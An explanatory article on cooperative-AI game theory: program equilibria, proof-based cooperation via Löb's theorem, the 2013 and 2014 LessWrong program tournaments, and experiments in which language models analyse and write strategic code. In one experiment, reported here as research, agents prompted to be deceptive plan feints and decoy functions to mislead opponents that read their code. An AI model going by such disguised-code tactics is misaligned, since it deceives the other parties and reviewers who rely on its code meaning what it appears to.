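# Testing cooperative-AI theory on reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

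## The games, the agents and what an experiment can show about a theorem

Cooperative AI is the study of how agents whose interests only partly align can reach outcomes they all prefer over conflict. The agents may be people, firms, states or machines. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed it as a distinct field within AI research in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020).

Some theorems in cooperative AI concern agents that can do things people rarely can, such as reading each other's decision procedures or running a copy of each other before acting. Selfish agents with these abilities can cooperate even in a single encounter where ordinary game theory predicts that they will not. Researchers have since tested these ideas on reinforcement-learning and language-model agents. To understand what such tests can show, a reader needs to know a few games, some definitions and roughly how the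 agents work.

### The games

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. In a one-shot game, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choices. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below are those that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

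| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it is strictly dominant. The same holds for Column, so both defect and earn 1 each, though both would have earned 2 by cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two.

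A little algebra makes the trap plainer. Let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. Row's expected payoff is

1 + 2q − p.

Row controls only p, which has a minus sign in the formula, so Row's payoff falls as p rises if q is fixed. Suppose instead that q rises by k for every unit by which p rises. Row's payoff then changes by 2k − 1 per unit of p, so Row gains by cooperating when k exceeds one half. Agents can tie q to p by reading each other's code, simulating each other or making conditional promises. Contracts change the payoffs themselves.

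Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Here each driver's best choice depends on the other's. Going straight is best against a driver who swerves (a payoff of 1.5 rather than 1), but swerving is best against one who goes straight (0.5 rather than 0), so the aggressive action does not dominate. Each driver would like the other to be the one who swerves.

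The trust game adds a difference of roles. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe it in money: an investor can hand $10 to a second player, the sum triples on the way, and the recipient of the $30 may return any part of it. If the recipient returns $15, both end up better off than if the investor had kept the money. But a selfish recipient returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this hands over nothing. Tewolde and colleagues compress the story into a single simultaneous choice:

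| | Recipient shares | Recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping is the recipient's dominant strategy. The investor has no dominant strategy and should invest if the recipient will share (10 against 6) and hold back otherwise (4 against 0). The investor can rule out sharing, because the recipient has no reason to share, and then conclude that not investing is best. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. It is more demanding than the reasoning needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the investor has to consider someone else's incentives.

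A social dilemma is a game in which all players would do better if all cooperated, but each either gains by defecting whatever the others do or is led to defect by reasoning about them. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game both qualify. Chicken does not in this strict sense, though some authors call it a social dilemma too. The public goods game is a version with more players. In a three-player example, each player starts with one point, and contributing it adds half a point to every player's payoff. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player who keeps the point while the other two contribute earns 2.

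A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and a third in which each driver swerves with probability one half. In the third, they crash one time in four and earn 0.75 each on average, less than if both had swerved. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off, such as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

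Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium players end up in when there are several, and the stag hunt isolates it. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters who both hunt stag earn 1 each. A hunter who hunts hare earns 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone loses 1.2. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Nobody has a motive to cheat, but with these payoffs a hunter should hunt stag only if the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to do the same. Two cautious hunters can therefore keep hunting hare indefinitely.

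### The agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It acts according to a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent observes. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, which in larger agents are the weights of a neural network. To train such agents on a game, the experimenter uses the game's payoffs as rewards and has the agents play many rounds. After each batch of rounds, a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's numbers to make the actions that brought higher rewards more probable. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by the formula above, raising p lowers the expected payoff at any value of q, so the average update lowers p for both agents until both defect. The agents play a repeated game only if their policies take past rounds as input. Otherwise they face the same one-shot game each time, however many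 rounds they train for.

A language-model agent starts from a neural network that developers have trained to continue text, then to follow instructions and, in many recent models, to reason at length before answering. Its weights normally stay fixed while it plays. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt, and ordinary software reads the reply and works out the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues tell the model that its objective is to maximise its total points, give the actions neutral labels (A0 and A1), and list the points for each combination of actions. The model replies with a percentage for each action, and the software draws an action with those probabilities. To add a contract or a mediator, the experimenter adds a description of it to the prompt. This is more convenient than building a new reinforcement-learning agent for each mechanism, because the same language model can be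 used with all of them.

Training pushes a reinforcement-learning agent towards higher payoffs, whereas a language model is only instructed to be selfish and may follow that instruction loosely. Language models have also learned a good deal of game theory. In a transcript that Tewolde and colleagues reproduce, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma behind the neutral labels, derived the expression 2q + 1 − p, and defected. It is hard to tell how much of such an answer is reasoning and how much is recall.

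### What the theorems promise

Most results in this field are existence results, which show that a cooperative equilibrium exists. This is because, to prove a result, a theorist writes down one strategy for each player, confirms that everyone cooperates when all players use these strategies, and checks that no player gains by switching to another strategy.

The textbook case is a repeated game. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 3 in the current round and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The first total is at least as large as the second whenever δ is at least one half, so grim trigger is then an equilibrium.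 The proof does not show how two players would come to adopt grim trigger, and always defecting is also an equilibrium at every value of δ.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for several mechanisms. It applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium and any combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to that equilibrium. The players can obtain the preferred payoffs in equilibrium if they can delegate their choice to a mediator, whose action depends on who else has delegated, or sign an enforced contract that transfers payoff between them. They can also do so if they play repeatedly, or see detailed records of their partners' past dealings, provided that another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain best responses in every situation that could arise, so nobody relies on an empty threat. But Tewolde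 and colleagues point out that unconditional defection by everyone remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under every one of these mechanisms.

Stronger results are hard to obtain. For repeated games, the folk theorems show that an enormous range of payoffs, good and bad, is possible in equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that even in a two-player one-shot game, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. Learning algorithms are often guaranteed to reach some equilibrium, but seldom the best one.

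An experiment cannot refute an existence theorem, because the theorem is true of any agents that meet its assumptions. The theorem is also not enough by itself to predict what agents will do. It shows that the same payoffs are possible under contracts and under repetition, so if agents cooperate far more under contracts, the cause must be something the theorem does not include.

### Four things an experiment can test

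An agent can play only the strategies it can represent. A policy that takes no input is just a fixed probability of cooperating, so it cannot learn grim trigger however long it trains. For language models, the limit is largely comprehension. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models play games in which players submit programs instead of actions, and measured how well the models could predict and classify the programs' strategies. A model that misreads its opponent's code will miss a program equilibrium (a stable set of programs that can read one another) for reasons unrelated to incentives.

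An agent that can represent a strategy may still be far from finding it. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish sustaining a cooperative equilibrium from reaching one, and think reaching one is often harder, because agents that have never cooperated have no experience from which to learn that cooperation would benefit them and last. Evidence from standard learning algorithms supports this. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that these algorithms have ended in mutual defection in both repeated games and program games, although both kinds of game have cooperative equilibria.

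How strongly a success supports the theory depends on what the experimenter supplied. Agents that choose from a short menu of ready-made strategies have less to discover than agents that start from random weights, and a prompt that mentions the cooperative idea reveals part of the answer. The natural control is the same game without the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues found that current language models defect in that game almost without exception, so any cooperation that appears with the mechanism is probably at least partly due to it.

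A strategy that agents have found may still not survive, because exploiters, agents that profit from trusting ones, can take its gains, and selection among competing types can eliminate it. The usual model of selection is the replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. If unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors meet at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and cooperators make up a share x of the population, cooperators earn 2x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x. In the simplest version of the model, each type's next share is its present share times its payoff, divided by the population's average payoff. A cooperator share that starts at 1/2 then falls to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/21 over the next three steps.

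Agents that cooperate only with each other do better, since a defector that arrives among them earns 1 while they earn 2. But replicator dynamics only change the proportions of the types the experimenter included at the start and never add a new exploiter, so survival is weak evidence of robustness if those types were weak competitors.

Even when agents can find a cooperative strategy that resists invasion, they may still settle on a bad equilibrium. A mechanism that makes cooperation stable without making defection unstable leaves them with something like the stag hunt. Measuring how often agents settle on each equilibrium across many runs with different starting points is therefore much more informative than a single cooperative run. Pairing agents that have never met is a harder test. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may follow the equilibrium that suits it slightly better,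 and the combined strategies may then be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome, as when two drivers in chicken both hold out for their preferred equilibrium and crash.

### Where the programme came from

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2020, starts from the risk of destructive conflict, coercion and wasteful social dilemmas among very powerful AI systems. In a preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, explains that the agenda was motivated by its view that strategic threats by such systems, or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering.

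Much of Clifton's agenda therefore concerns credibility and bargaining. Clifton proposed program equilibrium as a model of agents that can inspect one another, and Tobias Baumann's idea of surrogate goals as a way to draw threats towards something harmless. Clifton also suggested that two states disputing a territory could agree on a simulator of the war and divide the territory according to a draw from it. Each side keeps its chance of winning and avoids the losses of war, if the loser of the draw honours the result. Importantly for experiments, Clifton cautioned that machine-learning systems may not behave like the rational agents of game theory at all.

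In a broader paper later that year, Dafoe and colleagues sorted the capabilities that cooperation requires into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. They pointed out that better information cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant, but a conditional commitment can. If Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. If Row instead promised to cooperate unconditionally, Column would defect and get 3.

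They also argued that machine learning had spent too much effort on games of pure conflict such as chess and go. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of citations of multi-agent work were to studies of such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for research on these problems, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web page about the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

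Conitzer and Oesterheld narrowed the subject again in 2023, to game theory for advanced AI agents. They first argue that making each agent serve human goals is not enough, using a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower of the two levels determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, both earn 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. Undercutting by one level brings the same gain from every tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. With more quality levels, the agents' interests can come arbitrarily close to the human interest in quality without changing the result.

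The ways out that they propose run roughly from the familiar to the strange. The first is repetition, and the second is disarmament, in which players take turns verifiably giving up options. Next are cooperation between near-copies and cooperation between programs that read each other's source code. The last is the situation of an agent that cannot tell whether it is acting in the world or inside another agent's simulation. Equilibrium selection is an issue in all of them. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that the theory of program games assumes the designers who submit the programs are rational, and leaves open how an agent could learn to cooperate in this way by itself.

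## Programs that read each other's source code

People find it hard to make a promise like "I will cooperate if you do" binding, because neither side can see whether the other means it. Program games build on the fact that a computer program can contain this condition in its code, and another program can read that code before either acts.

A program game is based on an ordinary game with players 1 to n, in which player i has a finite set of actions and a payoff function uᵢ. In the program game, each player i chooses a program pᵢ instead of an action. Each program receives the text of all the others as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Player i's payoff, Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ), is the expected value of uᵢ when the players do what their programs output. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

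Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after reading its opponent's code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept. Tennenholtz (2004) formally defined it in *Program Equilibrium*, using the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use.

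### Exact copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. It never runs its opponent, so two CliqueBots cannot get stuck running each other endlessly. In Tennenholtz's small programming language, the two submitted files are named P1 and P2, and the program only has to test whether P1 = P2. In an ordinary language, the program must first reproduce its own text, which programmers call quining.

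The payoffs below are Row's for a few programs, using the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects). CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

| Row's program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against CliqueBot plus a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
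| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot plus a comment** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. This is an equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switched would earn at most 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit DefectBot, since no program earns more than 1 against it.

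The last row and column show the weakness. A comment is a note in the code for human readers, which the computer ignores. If Row's programmer adds one, the two programs still do the same thing, but their texts differ. Each program detects the difference and defects, and both players earn 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses this example to argue that the equilibrium is too fragile for real systems. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that the original inventors' programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. Programmers who both want to cooperate must therefore agree on an exact text beforehand.

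### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. Define player i's threat point vᵢ as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i, if i knows their strategies and responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of uᵢ).

Players may randomise their strategies, but only independently of one another. A combination of payoffs is feasible if some set of these strategies produces it, and individually rational if every player i gets at least vᵢ. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Ariel Rubinstein had published a folk theorem for games of this kind in 1998, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

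To prove it, Tennenholtz has all players submit the same program. It lists the strategy each player is supposed to follow and, for each player i, the strategies with which the others can hold i to vᵢ. If all the texts match, each program plays its owner's assigned strategy. If player i's text differs, the other programs play the strategies that punish i, who then gets at most vᵢ and gains nothing by deviating. With two players, the converse holds because either can submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays the random mixture that guarantees the threat point, so no equilibrium can give either player less than that.

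A similar theorem holds for repeated games, but players in those games can punish a deviation only after it happens, and the threat deters them only if enough rounds are likely to follow. Programs that read each other's source code detect a deviation before anyone has acted, so a single round is enough.

The theorem also allows unequal outcomes in equilibrium. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree that Row cooperates with probability 0.6 and Column always cooperates. Row then expects 1 + 2 − 0.6 = 2.4, and Column expects 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2. This is an equilibrium because both expect more than their threat point of 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Column would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, but cannot get it by changing only its own program.

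Two of Tennenholtz's assumptions matter when running such a game. The programming language has no loops, so every program finishes, and a player who submits a malformed program receives a very low payoff while everyone else receives a very high one.

### Cooperation by proof

A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but would still have to foresee every program worth cooperating with. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself how an unfamiliar opponent would act. If two programs try to do this by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoided this regress by using proofs, and Caspar Oesterheld later found that adding a little randomness also stops it.

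Their program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a very large number. If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will cooperate.

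Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This is surprising because it seems that neither can go first, so both should fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first. Vladimir Slepnev proved the result in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955.

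Write □p for "p is provable". Löb's theorem says that if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves □p → p (if p is provable, then p is true), it also proves p. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. From the code, □B → A and □A → B. Now suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This argument uses nothing beyond the code of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. Peano arithmetic therefore proves

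□(A and B) → (A and B),

which is the premise of Löb's theorem with "A and B" in place of p. So it proves "A and B" outright. The proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p", which Gödel's methods show must exist. Suppose ψ is provable. The system can then also prove that ψ is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two results, it proves p. By the premise □p → p, p is true. This shows that if ψ is provable, then p, which is ψ itself. So ψ is provable, and p follows.

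The outcome depends on which action a proof triggers. By the same argument, two programs that each defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect.

FairBot responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written in the language of recursion theory, which the original programs could not do.

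From a selfish player's point of view, FairBot has a flaw, because it cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. For this second proof it uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only because no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it lacks proofs of false statements. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and is as safe from exploitation as FairBot.

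However, no program can be best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal, but also found obstacles. How well a program does therefore depends on which other programs people submit.

### What the search costs

The original FairBot can search forever when no proof exists, so nobody could run it as described. Critch replaced it with a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. The argument above may no longer hold for this version, because the proof of mutual cooperation must fit within the limit and is also about searches up to that limit.

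Critch showed that the proof does fit when k is large. Let p(k) be the statement that two such FairBots cooperate. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that p(k) holds if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then p(k) holds for every k above some threshold, provided f grows fast enough. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The proof has to include the number k, but writing k in binary takes only about log k digits, so the proof grows far more slowly than the space available for it. Critch extended the result to pairs of quite different programs, which cooperate if each one does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and if each allows longer proofs against opponents with longer code.

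The limit restricts the length of the proof, though, and does little to bound computing time. A program that tries every string would face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 characters even in a two-letter alphabet. Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might be intractably long and that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote software that efficiently calculates, without search, the outcome of a match between programs defined entirely by what is provable about their opponents. The software is useful for checking the theorems but does not help against arbitrary code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible in practice.

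### The tournaments

In the summer of 2013, members of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues had worked out their results at a workshop that April, and contestants discussed FairBot and PrudentBot while preparing their entries.

Each contestant submitted a function written in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, and the highest total score won half a bitcoin. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had defected. The organiser intended this rule to remove any incentive to fail or to make an opponent fail. Programs did not play against themselves, and contestants could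 not copy each other's code, so CliqueBot would have had no program to cooperate with.

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the organiser reported that the top three of 21 programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner scored 39 points and defected about 80 per cent of the time.

Luck strongly affected the tournament's results. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the whole tournament another 100 times, their average scores came within 0.1 of each other. By average score, a program by a contestant called Quinn came first with 37.1 points, one by selbram came second with 36.2, and the three random players dropped to third, sixth and seventh.

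Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. Quinn expected to earn only one point from those opponents anyway, and the delay could make an opponent that was simulating the program run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. Lowering an opponent's score gains nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where players care only about their own payoffs, but it helps in a contest for first place, so players still had an incentive to do it despite the organiser's penalty.

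Programs that simulated their opponents did better than the original ranking suggests. Four entries were long programs with timers to cut off slow simulations, and three of them averaged in the top five. They did not get there mainly by cooperating with each other. Selbram's entry, one of the three, was meant to mimic its opponents after a test for meaningful simulation. Selbram had expected many similar programs and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the entry defected every time in the original run. BloodyShrimp, whose program averaged fourth, attributed many of its successful defections to a deliberate exploit.

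Nshepperd wrote the fourth long program, a loose adaptation of PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proof. It crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and its average placing was fourteenth. Nshepperd had also removed the test that would have let it exploit unconditional cooperators, for fear of provoking other programs, but three such cooperators entered. One entrant chose unconditional cooperation after reading the discussion and guessing that sophisticated programs would cooperate with a simple cooperator but might fail to cooperate with each other.

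Analysing an opponent's code was harder than running it. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text what the program will do, and one contestant who planned to analyse the text never finished the entry. Contestants who wanted to predict an opponent mostly ran its code instead. This works poorly against a random player, which may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match.

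A second tournament, in 2014, made cooperation easier. Under the rules in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, each match lasted 100 rounds, programs could simulate each other before moving, and weak performers were eliminated between stages. Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated their opponents to check whether defection would be punished, and cooperated if it would. One of them, DavidMonRoBot, kept its simulations short so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to run out of time.

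Repeated play probably explains much of this success. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, would have done about as well. A variant of tit-for-tat that ran no simulations had the second-highest average score, although it never won. The most elaborate entry, Pip, used almost 500 lines of code to sort its opponents into types and plan against them. It never got past the first stage, and when the organiser later matched it against a copy of itself, both copies defected.

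## Language models that write and read each other's programs

Contestants in the 2013 tournament mostly failed to analyse one another's code, and programs that only compare texts stop cooperating if someone adds a comment. A language model can read an unfamiliar program, work out roughly what it does, and write programs itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used both abilities, first testing whether models understand strategic code and then having them play program games against each other.

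### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), uses 239 strategies from Axelrod, a public Python library for research on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds. Each strategy is a program of 23 to 278 lines. The model receives the source code and has to answer yes or no to whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They obtained the correct answers by running the matches.

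A model can get the answer from a program's name, such as "Tit For Tat", with almost no analysis. A second version of the test, called masked, therefore removes the comments and replaces the class names with uninformative ones. A third, called obfuscated, also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. Both versions keep the programs' logic the same. The obfuscating software left traces of the original name in about 2 per cent of the programs.

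| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **Kimi K2** | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other four were prompted to think step by step, which made a large difference. When Mistral Small had to answer at once, it scored 40.2 per cent on the original code, worse than a coin toss. Obfuscation lowered the four stronger models' scores by less than four percentage points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code.

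Models did significantly worse on the 85 programs that use randomness than on the other 154. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the correct answer for these programs depends partly on chance. For example, a program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round gets through ten rounds without defecting only about 35 per cent of the time.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent in every SPARC match cooperates unconditionally. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates therefore both cooperate in all ten rounds and get the same label, yet a selfish player should cooperate with the first and exploit the second. A high score shows that a model can trace code, but not that it can tell which programs would punish a defection, which is what it needs to know in a program game. The people who wrote the Axelrod strategies also had no reason to mislead a reader.

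### Ten chances to rewrite

For the games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Two agents played ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, each agent wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python function, and the two functions then played ten rounds of a base game. In every round, a function received the moves so far, its own source code and the opponent's current source code. Before writing its next function, each agent saw the opponent's previous code and the history of earlier meta-rounds, but never the opponent's English plan. The experimenters repeated the procedure ten times.

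One base game was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid containing one red and one blue coin. Picking up any coin earns a point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points, so the combined score falls by 1. Tit-for-tat appears throughout the training data of language models, whereas a good Coin Game program has to handle movement as well as incentives.

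The agents differed only in their instructions. Plain maximisers were told to get the highest score they could and defend it. Cooperative agents had the same goal but were told to pursue it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents were told they could mislead the opponent wherever it helped, and their prompt included a reminder that the opponent would read their code.

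All three types generally earned the most against a cooperative agent. Plain maximisers and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. Plain maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

The experimenters had another model, GPT-4o, compare each agent's plan and code with the opponent's from the previous meta-round to identify what each program was meant to do. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first meta-round as independent of what the opponent had done. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints (programs written mainly to mislead) more than rarely. Cooperative agents mostly wrote counter-measures and sometimes copied the opponent's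 logic, while plain maximisers mixed exploitation with defence.

These labels are better evidence of intention than of success, because GPT-4o could read the private plan, where the deceptive prompt told agents to describe any planned deception. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent in the ninth meta-round worked out that its opponent chased coins by a fixed rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next step, test each of its own moves against that prediction and choose the best. It also planned to disguise this by copying helper functions from the opponent so that the code would look "harmless and familiar", adding a decoy function containing a naive rule, and leaving out any mention of simulation.

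The submitted function does look one step ahead, but it lacks the decoy and does not hide the loop that tries out each move. It ranks moves by its own points minus the opponent's, although the instruction was to maximise its own score, so it treats a game that allows cooperation as purely competitive. It also predicts the opponent's moves from a built-in version of the rule the opponent used in the previous meta-round, without reading the opponent's current source code. It would therefore have mispredicted an opponent that had since changed its rule.

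That was typical of later meta-rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured code-reading by tracing whether the opponent's source code, once passed to a function, affected any later variable or condition. In both games, this measure was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became steadily simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which ignore the opponent's code and respond to its moves. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex until the last meta-round.

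### Which instructions survive selection

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked which of the three types would spread in a population. They put the average payoffs into a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is what type i earns against type j, and applied the replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the share of type i and x is the list of all three shares, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

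The first term in the brackets is type i's average payoff, and the second is the whole population's. A population of a single type is stable if that type earns more against itself than either of the other types earns against it.

In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is effective and easy to write, whereas cooperating in the Coin Game requires harder spatial reasoning.

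They describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence is weaker than that term suggests. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other program, whereas the only alternatives here were programs that one model wrote under two other prompts. In the 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma they used for the payoff matrix, two tit-for-tat programs earn 150 points each. A program that plays tit-for-tat but defects in the final round earns 152 against tit-for-tat, so it could invade a population of tit-for-tat players. The replicator dynamics would show this only if one of the three types already wrote such programs.

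### Did code-reading or repetition do the work?

The base games were repeated, so ordinary reciprocity could produce cooperation even if no program read another. The fall in code-reading and the drift to tit-for-tat suggest that reciprocity produced most of the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models also cooperate in the iterated game when their strategies cannot read each other. Willis and colleagues found consistent cooperative biases in ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that setting, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, which extends their experiment to newer models.

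The agents did keep reading code between matches, since nine programs in ten responded to what the opponent had submitted before. But an agent that has read only the code from the previous match can respond to a new, defecting program only after that program has had a chance to gain from defecting. This is again a form of reciprocity, in which agents respond to whole programs instead of single moves.

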